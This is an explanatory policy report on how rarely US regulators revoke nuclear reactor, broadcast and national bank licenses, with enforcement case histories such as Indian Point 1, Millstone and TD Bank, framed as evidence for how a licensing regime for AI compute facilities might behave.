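# Why nuclear, bank and broadcast licenses are almost never revoked, and what that predicts for licensing AI compute facilities

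## What revocation is and how to count it

A license is government permission to do something that would be illegal without it. In the United States, running a nuclear power reactor, a bank or a broadcast station requires one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations, and the Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury Department, gives national banks their charters. All three regulators can legally take that permission back, but they almost never take it from a large business that is still running.

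The reasons licenses are rarely revoked matter outside the nuclear, banking and broadcast industries. A government that licensed AI compute facilities (data centers, or linked groups of them, large enough to train or run the most advanced AI models) would have the same power over some very large businesses, and the older agencies' records are evidence of how it might behave. But how rare revocation is depends a good deal on what counts as losing a license.

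The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" to include permits, certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". A bank's charter, which allows it to exist as a bank, can therefore be considered alongside a reactor's operating license.

### Ways to lose a license

Revocation is an order that ends a license before its term is over and against the holder's will, usually after written notice and a chance to correct the violation. Nonrenewal is a refusal to extend a license that has reached the end of its term. The effect on the holder is much the same. A regulator cannot simply let a license expire if the holder has applied for renewal properly and on time. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, that holder keeps the license until the agency makes a final decision.

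A suspension is a temporary order to stop operating. It can cost the holder a great deal of money, but the holder keeps the license and can resume operating when the order ends.

Holders can also exit on their own, through surrender or forced sale. In a surrender, the holder gives up the license, often to end a case it expects to lose. In a forced sale, the holder sells the business because it thinks the regulator will otherwise take the license, and the plant, bank or station carries on under a new owner. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a national bank convicted of money laundering can lose its charter, but a buyer who acquires the bank in good faith does not face that risk, which can make a sale attractive.

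Administrative cancellation is the loss of a license for unpaid fees, long silence or abandonment, usually after the business has stopped or nearly stopped. Broadcasting has the clearest example. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a station that transmits nothing for 12 months in a row loses its license at the end of that period, regardless of the license's terms. No accusation against the owner is needed. The FCC can later extend or reinstate the license if fairness calls for it.

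Revoking a reactor's license does not necessarily close the plant. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC may revoke a license, order a takeover of the plant and keep it running for as long as "the public convenience and necessity" require, with just compensation for the owner. A count of revocations therefore shows how many owners lost their licenses, and the number of plants that shut down could be smaller.

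### The three licensing systems

The NRC licenses commercial reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The statute (FindLaw) limits a license to 40 years from the day the agency authorizes operation, and allows the NRC to renew it. Renewals have so far added 20 years at a time, and in May 2026 the NRC listed 18 reactors with recent renewals of that length. In July 2026 the agency proposed longer renewals (NRC, 2026). The new term would be 40 years, and most US reactors already run past their original 40 years on renewed licenses, as Nuclear News reported in *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A month later, Nuclear News reported in *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) that the final rule was expected in December. A reactor owner faces a renewal decision once in several decades, and would face it less often under the proposal.

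Between renewals, the NRC can act on the grounds in a regulation known by its number, 10 CFR 50.100. The NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* contains four main ones:

- The application, or a later statement of fact that the NRC required, contained a false statement that mattered.
- Something has come to light that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.
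- The owner has failed to build or run the plant as the permit or license requires.
- The owner has violated the Act, an NRC regulation or order, or a term of the license.

The NRC may revoke, suspend or modify the license, in whole or in part, on any of these grounds. In March 2026 the agency finalized an alternative set of licensing rules, called Part 53. The revocation provision in Part 53, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses and approvals for cause* (copy at CustomsMobile), has nearly the same wording, so new reactor designs licensed under Part 53 will be subject to the same grounds.

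A national bank's charter, by contrast, has no term, so it cannot end through nonrenewal. Congress gave national banks ninety-nine-year terms in 1922 and removed the end date in 1927, according to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a national bank now lasts until shareholders with two-thirds of the stock dissolve it, it loses its charter for breaking the law, Congress terminates it, or a receiver winds it up. (A receiver takes over a bank, typically one that has failed, and settles its affairs.)

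The general ground for taking away a national bank's charter, under 12 U.S.C. 93, is that its directors knowingly violated the national banking laws or knowingly let the bank's officers or employees do so. The Comptroller must sue, and a federal court must find the violation, before the bank can be declared dissolved. The Comptroller's own office handles a separate process that can follow a criminal conviction for money laundering or certain cash-reporting offenses. States also charter banks, under their own laws and through their own agencies, so the rate at which national charters are lost should be calculated from the number of national banks, not all US banks.

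The FCC licenses a station for at most eight years. It may renew the license for up to eight more if it finds that renewal would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, and it may choose a shorter period as a mild penalty. The license stays in force until any hearings and court review are over. Before 1996, Congress set shorter maximum terms, which were three years until 1981 and then five for television and seven for radio. An owner who broadcast from 1960 to 1980 would have come up for renewal six or seven times, compared with two or three times from 2000 to 2020. The number of nonrenewals per decade could therefore fall just because the FCC had fewer decisions to make.

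For revocation in the middle of a term, 47 U.S.C. 312 contains seven grounds. Four of them resemble the reactor grounds: knowing false statements, facts that would have justified refusing the license at the start, failure to operate as the license requires, and violation of communications law or FCC rules. The others are violating a final FCC order to stop some practice, breaking the criminal laws on broadcast lotteries, wire fraud and obscene or indecent language, and denying candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. (Noncommercial educational stations are exempt from the duty to candidates.)

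Failures to follow the license and violations of FCC rules are grounds for revocation only if they are "willful or repeated". The U.S. Code defines these terms in a way that makes the bar low. An act is willful if the holder did it deliberately, even with no intention of breaking any rule. It is repeated if it happened more than once or went on for more than a day. Under the literal wording, a station that twice misses a filing deadline in the FCC's rules has given the Commission a ground to revoke its license.

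Broadcast and reactor licenses can also be revoked for antitrust violations. A court that finds a broadcaster guilty of an antitrust violation in radio communications may order its license revoked. If a court finds that a reactor licensee violated antitrust law, the NRC, rather than the court, may suspend or revoke the license under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

The grounds for revoking reactor and station licenses are broad, so a lack of grounds is unlikely to explain why revocation is rare. It would be remarkable for a company to run a reactor for forty years without violating a single NRC regulation. But Congress wrote "may", so the NRC and the FCC can revoke a license over a violation but don't have to. The general bank provision is narrower, because the Comptroller has to prove what the directors knew and persuade a judge. Narrow grounds might therefore help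 explain why revocation is rare for banks.

### The counting rule

A useful count separates license losses into three classes. Formal losses are formal revocations and nonrenewals where the holder is an operating licensee, meaning its business is running and has customers. Exits under pressure are surrenders and sales that holders made to escape a case. Administrative cancellations are the third class. The count excludes suspensions, fines, short renewals and partial revocations, because the holder still has a license afterwards. It also excludes bank failures, in which a regulator puts an insolvent bank into receivership. The charter ends because the bank has run out of money, and the receivership would have followed even if its directors had obeyed every rule.

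Suppose an agency has 1,000 licensees operating at the start of a decade, and 12 of them lose their licenses by the end of it.

| Class | Losses in ten years | Share of 1,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Formal losses | 1 | 0.1% |
| Exits under pressure | 4 | 0.4% |
| Administrative cancellations | 7 | 0.7% |
| All losses | 12 | 1.2% |

From the same files, an official who wanted the agency to look strict could correctly report that 1.2% of licensees lost their licenses, and a critic could correctly report 0.1%. Most of the difference comes from seven businesses that had stopped paying their fees or stopped operating. The best measure of how often the agency's power over licenses removed an owner is probably the formal losses plus the exits under pressure, which comes to 0.5%. All three figures cover a decade, so the annual rates are a tenth as large, and people do confuse the two.

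Sorting these exits sometimes takes judgment, because owners sell and close businesses for many reasons, and an owner who leaves during an investigation may have planned to leave anyway. A reasonable test is whether the regulator had opened, or explicitly threatened, a case that could have ended in the loss of the license. Even with this test, the count will include some exits that had little to do with the regulator and omit owners who expected a case and left before the regulator threatened one.

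Labels can also mislead. An agency may title an order "revocation" when it acts over unpaid fees or against an owner who abandoned the business years ago. This report counts both as administrative cancellations. Exits under pressure that were never labeled revocations are harder to catch. An owner who cannot afford to fight a revocation case might switch off the transmitter and let the license expire after 12 months, and the file would then show only that the station had gone silent. The total also depends on whether a tally counts owners or licenses, since one company can hold a dozen licenses.

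Sorting the losses takes care of the numerator, but the denominator is a more serious problem. The total number of licensees is the natural choice and easy to get, but most licensees in most years have done nothing that would lead anyone to consider revocation. A rate of 0.1% across all licensees therefore doesn't show what is likely to happen to one that has been caught in something serious.

In the example, the agency formally revoked one of 1,000 licenses in a decade. If only 2 licensees committed serious violations in that time, the agency revoked the license of one of the two violators, and the other licensees may have behaved well because they expected the same treatment. If 200 committed serious violations, it revoked the license of only one in 200, and licensees had little reason to fear revocation. The rate across all licensees is 0.1% in both cases. A low revocation rate therefore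 cannot show by itself whether the threat of revocation deters serious violations or licensees do not believe it.

So we also need a second rate, which divides revocations by the number of licensees that committed serious violations. That number is hard to get. The legal grounds for revocation are too broad to identify these licensees, since nearly every NRC or FCC licensee might have given grounds at some point. The regulator usually decides which violations are serious, in the same proceeding in which it picks the penalty. If it doesn't want to revoke, it has some reason to describe the violation in milder terms, which removes the case from the denominator. The count also misses the many cases that settle before anyone makes a finding, and the violations the regulator never discovers.

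The number of licensees that faced a revocation hearing or paid a very large fine is a useful substitute for the number of serious violators, but each measure biases the revocation rate in a known direction. Regulators mostly open revocation hearings when they are already prepared to revoke, so a rate based on hearings overstates how likely an ordinary serious violator is to lose its license. A rate based on large fines understates it, because regulators have often already decided to let the licensees they fine keep their licenses.

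## The record at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), appear never to have revoked the license of a running power reactor. In 2022 the NRC listed 92 operating power reactors and 37 that had closed, and none of these 129 seems to have lost its license that way. This conclusion rests partly on the absence of any known case. But a revocation would have taken a large source of electricity off the grid and probably started years of litigation, so it is unlikely to be both missing from the NRC's records and unnoticed by the agency's many critics.

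The AEC had an obvious reason to be lenient. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it, and Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the two jobs proved incompatible. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, said he feared that unnecessary regulation would destroy the new industry before it got started. But Congress gave the NRC only the regulatory job when it split up the AEC in the mid-1970s, and the NRC doesn't seem to have revoked a running reactor's license in the half century since either. So the duty to promote the industry can't explain the NRC's record, though it may explain the AEC's.

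### Indian Point 1

The nearest case is Indian Point 1, a reactor north of New York City that produced about a fifth as much heat as either of the two later units beside it. Its owner, Consolidated Edison, shut it down on October 31, 1974, because its emergency cooling system did not meet the federal requirements of the time. The company removed the fuel from the core the next year. This history comes from *Approval of Decommissioning Plan and Amendment of License* (Taylor 1996), a memo to the commissioners from the NRC's top staff official.

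In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC's safety record, petitioned the agency to revoke Unit 1's license. It also asked the NRC to suspend operation of Units 2 and 3 immediately, according to the NRC's *Request for Action Under 10 CFR 2.206*. The following February the NRC ordered Consolidated Edison to show cause why it should not lose the Unit 1 license, and the company consented a month later. On June 19, 1980, the NRC revoked the company's authority to operate the unit and gave it 120 days to submit a decommissioning plan, according to the NRC's *Forwards 800619 order revoking authority to operate facility*. By then the reactor had been off for more than five and a half years. Units 2 and 3 kept their licenses and ran until 2020 and 2021.

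Even Indian Point Unit 1 kept its license. The license was due to expire in December 1969, but Consolidated Edison had applied for a full-term license five weeks earlier, so the old one stayed in force while the application was pending. The application was still pending in January 1996, when, as Taylor explains, the staff proposed changing the old license to one that allowed possessing the reactor but not operating it. The NRC's *Indian Point* page still lists the same license number for the unit, which is in decommissioning.

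Keeping such a license in force makes practical sense because a closed reactor still has radioactive material on site, and the license requires the owner to look after it. Unit 1's buildings also held systems that Unit 2 needed. Revoking the authority to operate may therefore be the most the NRC can sensibly do at any power reactor.

The counting rule excludes partial revocations, so if every reactor revocation is likely to be partial, the rule would produce a zero no matter how strict the NRC was. For reactors, it is fairer to count any permanent loss of the authority to operate. Indian Point 1 still doesn't qualify as a formal loss, because it had no operating business to lose.

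### What the NRC's orders do

The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the significant actions the agency has taken against reactor owners since 1996. One category, "Order Modifying, Suspending, or Revoking License", combines three kinds of order, so counting its entries without reading them could make revocation seem more common than it is.

A sample of these lists, covering 24 sites, contains 19 such orders. None of them revoked or suspended a power reactor's license.

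| What the order did | Number |
|---|---|
| Made binding what an owner had promised in mediation | 14 |
| Set a new deadline for a fire-safety application | 3 |
| Made binding other promises by an owner | 1 |
| Barred a research reactor from operating | 1 |

The first 18 are confirmatory orders, which make an owner's promises to the NRC legally enforceable. In return for these promises, the NRC usually drops the fine, the formal notice of violation, or both.

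Palisades, a plant in Michigan, has three of them. In one case, a reactor operator left the controls without permission and without handing over to a qualified colleague. In January 2012 the owner, Entergy, agreed to measures that included presenting a case study to its operators, writing to them about their responsibilities and assessing the department's safety culture. The NRC agreed not to issue a fine or a notice. In 2014 Entergy settled a case about a Palisades security manager who had assigned a supervisor to duties without checking his qualifications. The NRC thought the violation was willful, Entergy did not, and they settled without resolving the disagreement.

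Only one of the 14 mediated orders mentions a payment. Energy Northwest paid $35,000 after security officers at its Columbia plant in Washington State were willfully inattentive on duty, according to the NRC.

An order can even leave the owner better off. The Tennessee Valley Authority planned to apply in March 2012 to move its three Browns Ferry reactors to a newer fire-protection standard, but then asked for more time. The NRC issued an order, the same category of action as a revocation would be, that accepted a date a year later and extended its forbearance on the fire rules until then.

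The NRC's annual enforcement totals cover hospitals, industrial users and other licensees as well as reactors. They can't be used to count lost licenses because they don't separate revocations from confirmatory orders. In 2013 the agency took 75 escalated actions, of which 10 were orders. In 2020 it took 61, including 9 orders without fines, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

Aerotest, a research reactor in San Ramon, California, received the only order in the sample that barred anyone from operating. In July 2013 the NRC refused to renew its license because a foreign corporation owned the reactor, refused to allow a transfer of the license, and prohibited operation. Aerotest had already stopped running in October 2010. Inspections after the shutdown found cracks in the cladding of 22 fuel elements, and that December the NRC issued a notice of violation because the reactor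 had been running with damaged fuel. The damaged fuel led only to that notice and was not the basis for refusing renewal.

Aerotest's reactor produces 250 kilowatts of heat. Each Browns Ferry unit produces about 16,000 times as much, so the case is weak evidence about what the NRC would do to a large business. Even Aerotest's license seems to have remained in effect after the refusal, since the NRC still listed the reactor among operating research reactors in September 2022.

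### Reactors with serious violations

The NRC often finds violations that come close to the legal grounds for revocation, especially the ground covering false statements. In the sample, the NRC issued more than a dozen notices or fines for incomplete or inaccurate information.

Some cases involve falsified internal records, such as logs of fire patrols that nobody made. In others, owners gave the NRC inaccurate information. In 2014 Entergy sent the agency a letter that misstated how long its Palisades plant would continue to meet an engineering code's limits. NRC staff relied on that figure when they let the company depart from a regulatory requirement. The corrected analysis, submitted in 2015, gave a significantly shorter time. The NRC issued a notice of violation but no fine. In 2001 it had fined the plant $55,000 for incomplete or inaccurate letters that asked the agency to hold off enforcement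 and make an urgent change to the plant's operating limits.

The second rate defined earlier, revocations per serious violator, needs a measure of seriousness that doesn't depend on the penalty. The NRC's color grades come fairly close. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*, in 2000 the agency shifted from fines toward color-coded findings for most reactor safety violations. The colors rise in seriousness from Green through White and Yellow to Red. The group counted six Red findings in the years after the change.

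Three plants in the sample received Red findings:

- At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a single fault could have disabled all the pumps of a backup water system. The NRC issued three notices over Red findings there in 2002 and 2003.
- At Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, a badly degraded valve left one loop of an emergency cooling system unable to do its job. The owner appealed the grade, and the NRC upheld it in 2011 after an independent review.
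- At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, faulty changes and poor maintenance in the electrical system led to a catastrophic fire in the switchgear. The NRC issued the Red finding in April 2012.

These findings covered four reactors, because Point Beach has two, and none lost its license. On December 16, 2005, the NRC fined the owner of Point Beach $60,000 for giving the agency inaccurate information about an emergency drill. Six days later, the NRC renewed both reactors' licenses for another 20 years.

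Four reactors are too few to establish a rate. If the NRC revoked the license in a third of cases this serious, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no revocations in four cases. The record does rule out that a Red finding leads almost automatically to revocation, and the Point Beach renewal suggests that the agency treats even its worst grade as a problem to fix, and stops holding it against the plant afterward.

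### Shutdowns in place of revocation

The NRC is much more willing to shut down a reactor temporarily than to revoke its license. On March 13, 1979, it shut down five East Coast plants after engineers at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found an error in NRC-approved software used to design the supports for the main cooling pipes. The error led designers to assume earthquake forces only a sixth to a third of the correct size, so a severe earthquake might have brought down the supports and drained the reactor's coolant. The shutdowns took about 4 gigawatts of generating capacity offline, according to Devanney's blog post *without regard to economic and social*.

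The software error was not misconduct by the five owners, and Beaver Valley's staff had reported it themselves. The NRC was still willing to cut off a great deal of electricity to guard against an earthquake that might never happen. It did so two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, so it was not reacting to that accident. A general reluctance to shut down power plants is therefore not enough to explain why the agency doesn't revoke licenses.

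After the accident that wrecked Three Mile Island's Unit 2, the NRC kept the undamaged Unit 1 closed for years. Unit 1 then restarted under its existing license and ran until September 2019. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Both of the plant's large reactors later restarted, and the NRC renewed their licenses in 2003.

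The NRC does not always order a shutdown when plant staff fall asleep on duty. In 2005 it proposed a $60,000 fine at Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, because a control room supervisor had fallen asleep and the reactor operator who noticed did not immediately wake him. In 2009 it proposed a $65,000 fine at Peach Bottom itself, where several security officers had been deliberately inattentive on multiple occasions. The NRC seems to order a shutdown only when it believes something is wrong with the plant as a whole.

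Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, is a good example of such a shutdown. In 1996 all three reactors were in a long shutdown, partly because of deficiencies that the NRC and the plant's own staff had found. The NRC told the owner that the reactors would stay shut until the owner had adequate programs in place and had shown the agency that the programs worked. A confirmatory order that August also required the owner to have an independent third party oversee the repairs to the plant's design and configuration. The owner's three licenses remained valid throughout, but it could not run the reactors without the NRC's consent.

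A shutdown can cost the owner far more than any fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full output for a year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a price chosen only for illustration, the owner of a reactor shut down for that year would lose about $263 million in sales and still have to pay most of the staff. The largest fine in the sample is $450,000, against the owner of the Clinton plant in Illinois in 1997. Even the $5.45 million fine that the NRC imposed over reactor damage at Davis-Besse in 2005 is only about 2% of the lost sales.

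A year-long outage is therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for revocation as a measure of how severely the NRC treats reactor owners, because reactors also stay off for long repairs that the owner would have chosen anyway. Unlike a revocation, an outage ends when the plant is fixed, so the owner has a strong reason to spend money on repairs. The NRC also doesn't have to decide whether the company deserves to be in the business.

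Some reactors never restart after a shutdown. Millstone 1 closed permanently in July 1998, while the NRC renewed the licenses of Units 2 and 3 in 2005. Whether Millstone 1 counts as an exit under pressure depends on how strictly one applies the test. The NRC had not opened a case to revoke the license, but it had closed the plant indefinitely and put the burden on the owner to justify a restart. An owner who gives up at that point because of the repair bill has lost much the same thing as one whose license the agency revoked.

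The NRC applies its rules unevenly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019). The agency kept Fort Calhoun closed until the owner had corrected known safety problems, but it let the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California keep running. The report finds the same inconsistency in smaller matters. Inspectors found inadequate procedures and training at the LaSalle plant in Illinois and took no action against the owner, but the NRC made the owners of two other plants correct very similar problems.

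A simpler reason for the difference between Fort Calhoun and Diablo Canyon may be that Fort Calhoun was already shut down for refueling when the switchgear fire broke out. The NRC only had to withhold its consent to a restart to keep it closed, whereas closing Diablo Canyon would have meant ordering two running reactors to stop and defending that order. The units at Millstone were also down when the NRC set its conditions for restart, and Indian Point 1 and Aerotest had not run for years when the agency took away their authority to operate. The 1979 shutdowns show that the NRC will sometimes act against running plants, but it seems to need a much stronger reason to do so.

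### The renewals that the NRC took back in 2022

In 2022 the NRC shortened the licenses of four running reactors. It reversed renewals it had approved for two plants in 2019 and 2020, and left itself unable to complete renewals for three others, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*. The dates match the renewals of Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom. Both plants had received a second 20-year extension, which would have let their reactors run for about 80 years in total.

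The reason was a flaw in the environmental review. Before it renews a license, the NRC must study how the extra years of operation would affect the environment. Groups including the Natural Resources Defense Council and Friends of the Earth argued that the studies behind these renewals were inadequate, and the commissioners agreed. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, accused the NRC of bowing to pressure and warned that delay and added cost might discourage some owners from applying for a second renewal.

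Whoever was right, the decision was not a sanction. The NRC had not found that the owners broke any rule, and the flaw was in a review that was the agency's own responsibility. The owners could get the years back after the NRC finished a new rule on environmental reviews and the plants then revised their renewals to fit it, as the Breakthrough Institute explains. A tally of every license the NRC has cut back would include these four reactors, but they belong in none of the three classes of loss.

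The reversal still shows that the agency will take back something very valuable from a large operating licensee. The second extensions ran to between 2052 and 2054, but even without them the reactors were licensed until between 2032 and 2034. The NRC could therefore correct its mistake without forcing any of them to shut down for at least ten years.

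## The record at the bank chartering agencies

US regulators routinely close banks that have run out of money, but they almost never close a solvent bank for breaking the law, though they have three ways to do so. The Comptroller can sue to dissolve a national bank or, after a money-laundering conviction, hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, can withdraw a bank's insurance, which few banks could survive.

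### Suing to dissolve a national bank

The lawsuit dates from the National Bank Act of 1864. No count of these suits seems to have been published, but the Comptroller has had little reason to bring one since 1978, when Congress added fines to the same section of the U.S. Code. Unlike dissolution, a fine requires no lawsuit. Before adjustments for inflation, fines for the worst violations can reach $1 million or 1% of the bank's assets per day, whichever is less.

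The suit also covers only violations of the national banking laws. The laws against money laundering are elsewhere in the U.S. Code, so directors who let their bank launder drug money would not necessarily have given the Comptroller grounds to sue. Congress closed this gap in 1992 with a separate provision, 12 U.S.C. 93(d).

### The hearing after a money-laundering conviction

*FDIC Enforcement Policy*, a draft Rohit Chopra wrote as a member of the FDIC's board, traces the 1992 law to the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. The bank had allegedly served Saddam Hussein, the Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega and the Medellín drug cartel.

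The Comptroller's obligations after a conviction depend on the exact crime. Some of the crimes are violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for money laundering and report large cash transactions.

| The bank's conviction | The Comptroller's duty |
|---|---|
| Money laundering, or dealing in the proceeds of certain crimes (18 U.S.C. 1956 or 1957) | Must notify the bank of an intention to end its charter, and schedule a hearing |
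| Criminal violations of the Bank Secrecy Act (31 U.S.C. 5322 or 5324) | May do the same |
| Any other crime, such as obstructing a bank examination | None under this provision |

Even a mandatory hearing need not end in revocation. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller must weigh five factors:

- how much the directors and senior executives knew about the crime, or took part in it
- whether the bank had policies designed to prevent it
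- whether the bank cooperated fully with investigators
- what controls the bank has added since
- how badly the local community would miss the bank's deposit and credit services

The last factor favors any bank that a lot of people depend on, whatever it did.

Regulators had never used this power as of the fall of 2024, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Large banks faced serious money laundering cases in those 32 years, but the cases ended in ways that did not require the Comptroller to hold a hearing. HSBC in 2012 and U.S. Bancorp in 2018 avoided conviction by signing deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises.

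Riggs National Bank, where the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had deposited more than $10 million, pleaded guilty in 2005 to a criminal violation of the Bank Secrecy Act. The Comptroller could have held a hearing on revoking the bank's charter but did not have to. By then PNC, a larger bank, had agreed to buy Riggs, and the exemption for good-faith buyers would probably have protected PNC. Riggs therefore seems to have sold under pressure, although it might have sold anyway.

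Rabobank, N.A., the US subsidiary of a Dutch bank, pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to obstruct an examination by the Comptroller's office, the OCC, a crime that is not on the list in 93(d). The bank had concealed an outside firm's report on its Bank Secrecy Act program, and the OCC later fined the bank's former general counsel $50,000 and banned the lawyer from banking, according to Willkie Compliance Concourse's *GC fined for concealing failure to comply with Bank Secrecy Act* (2019). The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Comptroller to revoke the charter and the FDIC to end the insurance, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Public Citizen Calls on Comptroller of Currency to Revoke Rabobank Charter*, but Rabobank kept its charter.

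The Comptroller never had to weigh the five factors in any of these cases, so the record is better evidence of how prosecutors choose charges than of how the Comptroller would rule. Daniel Stipano, who spent 30 years at the OCC working on money-laundering rules and enforcement, told American Banker that a hearing alone would be very disruptive for a bank of any size, and perhaps for the wider economy. Congress made the hearing mandatory so that regulators would consider revocation. If prosecutors share Stipano's view, the requirement may have backfired by giving them a strong reason to pick a different charge.

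### Ending deposit insurance

The FDIC's power to end insurance matters most for state-chartered banks, whose charters the Comptroller cannot revoke. A bank that loses its insurance keeps its charter, but it would probably have to sell itself or close, because most people would not leave their savings in an uninsured bank.

The grounds for action are as broad as the NRC's. Under its rules, the FDIC can act over unsafe practices, an unsafe financial condition, or a violation of any applicable law, regulation or order. It must start a case against a state bank convicted of money laundering, as the Comptroller must against a national bank.

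The FDIC insured about 14,400 commercial banks in 1975. The agency reported that it started that year with four open cases to terminate a bank's deposit insurance and began five more, while four ended because the bank had fixed the problem or shut down. A bank had up to 120 days to make corrections before it faced a hearing. If it lost, its existing deposits stayed insured for another two years, which gave customers time to move their money.

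Some of these cases ended with the bank losing its insurance. In the late 1980s the FDIC ended the insurance of a bank that had too little capital and too many bad loans, and had not complied with an order to correct its problems. Because that bank was already in poor financial health, the case is weak evidence of what happens to a sound bank that breaks the law.

More recent figures come from the enforcement tables in the FDIC's *2007 Annual Report*, its reports for 2010 to 2015, and its *Annual Report 2024*.

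| Years | Enforcement actions of all kinds | Involuntary insurance terminations |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | 644 | 0 |
| 2010–2012 | 1,865 | 0 |
| 2013–2015 | 1,002 | 0 |
| 2022–2024 | 375 | 0 |
| Total | 3,886 | 0 |

Many of the 3,886 actions were against individual officers and directors, and some were voluntary terminations, so the total overstates how often the FDIC found a bank in serious violation. But the twelve years include the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks were in bad shape. In 2010, the FDIC issued 372 consent orders, in which a bank or a banker agrees to correct a problem. The FDIC seems to have come to rely on these orders where it might once have threatened to end a bank's deposit insurance.

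Insurance still ends for several banks each year. Sixteen banks terminated theirs voluntarily in 2024, including 14 that no longer had deposits and 2 whose deposits another bank had taken over.

### How failed banks lose their charters

When a bank runs out of money, the Comptroller can close it before any court review, whereas in a suit over misconduct the review comes first. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a national bank*, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings", and the bank then has 30 days to ask a court to remove the receiver.

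The Comptroller may appoint a receiver even for a solvent national bank, for example if its board has fewer than five members. The Comptroller can therefore close a bank overnight, and slow procedure is an obstacle on only some of the legal routes to closure.

Regulators have often used receivership. The FDIC counts 541 insured banks that failed from 1934 to 1977. In 1988, the worst year between 1934 and 1989, 280 banks failed or needed assistance to survive, according to CEIC's *United States Bank Failure and Assistance*. Two banks failed in 2024.

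Most customers barely notice when their bank closes. Thirteen insured banks failed in 1975, and at ten of them another bank took over the deposits the same day. At the other three, the FDIC began paying depositors within five days. In the 541 failures through 1977, 99.8% of depositors had received all their money or been assured that they would.

The method also works for fairly large banks. When Republic Bank of Philadelphia failed in April 2024, Fulton Bank took over all its deposits, about $4.4 billion in 130,000 accounts. The FDIC estimated its loss at $684 million.

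Insolvency makes a bank easier to close. The bank cannot go on paying its depositors for long, so keeping it open only postpones the harm. Its shareholders usually have little left to lose, so they have less reason to fight. Closing a profitable bank for misconduct would destroy something valuable, and its owners could afford very good lawyers to contest the closure.

But regulators could also arrange for another bank to take over a lawbreaking bank's deposits, so the risk to depositors is not a convincing reason to let a small or medium-sized bank keep its charter. It may be a convincing reason for the very largest banks, because few buyers could take over that many deposits.

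### TD Bank

The best modern test is TD Bank, N.A., a national bank owned by Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate reports of large cash transactions, and launder money.

Customers laundered about $671 million through the bank, sometimes with the help of five employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024). Some of these employees took payments to open accounts for a network that moved $39 million to Colombia. The bank also filed 564 cash reports that left out a person it knew was making the transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, or about $18.3 trillion. In 2021, a customer bought $1 million in bank checks with cash. One employee asked how that was not money laundering, and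 a colleague replied that it was.

The penalties, including the regulators' fines, totaled about $3.09 billion, but little of the criminal fine fell on the bank itself. The bank agreed to a $500,000 fine and forfeited $452 million connected with the crimes. Its US holding company, which also pleaded guilty, agreed to a fine of $1.43 billion.

The plea did not trigger a hearing on the charter because prosecutors charged the bank under the general federal conspiracy law, 18 U.S.C. 371, which is not on the list in 93(d). A conviction under the money-laundering law's own conspiracy clause would probably have required a hearing. Prosecutors charged the completed Bank Secrecy Act violations to the holding company, which has no bank charter. The conspiracy charge also limited the bank's own fine. The sentencing guidelines range was $300 million to $600 million, but the plea agreement treated $500,000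 as the legal maximum for that count.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Justice Department of arranging the charges to avoid the hearing. Warren (2024) called it "frankly ridiculous" to charge the bank with conspiring to neglect its own program when the bank itself had neglected it. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that December but did not directly answer the accusation. It confirmed that it had consulted the OCC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and Canada's bank regulator before settling the charges, and it listed eleven factors that prosecutors must consider, including harm to shareholders, employees and the public. The department's lawyers almost certainly knew how the charges would affect the charter, since they were discussing the case with the OCC.

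TD might have kept its charter even after a hearing. It would have done badly on the first two factors, because senior executives knew that the program had not kept up with the risks and left it that way for years. In 2013, the OCC had also taken action over weak controls at the bank.

TD's cooperation was mixed. Prosecutors cut the fine by 20% for cooperating, but they found that TD had not told them about a well-known gap in its monitoring that went back to at least 2008. The new controls were incomplete and not fully tested. TD's best argument would have been the community's need for its services, since it was a large retail bank. The Comptroller could reasonably have ruled either way, but would have had to explain the decision after a hearing on these facts.

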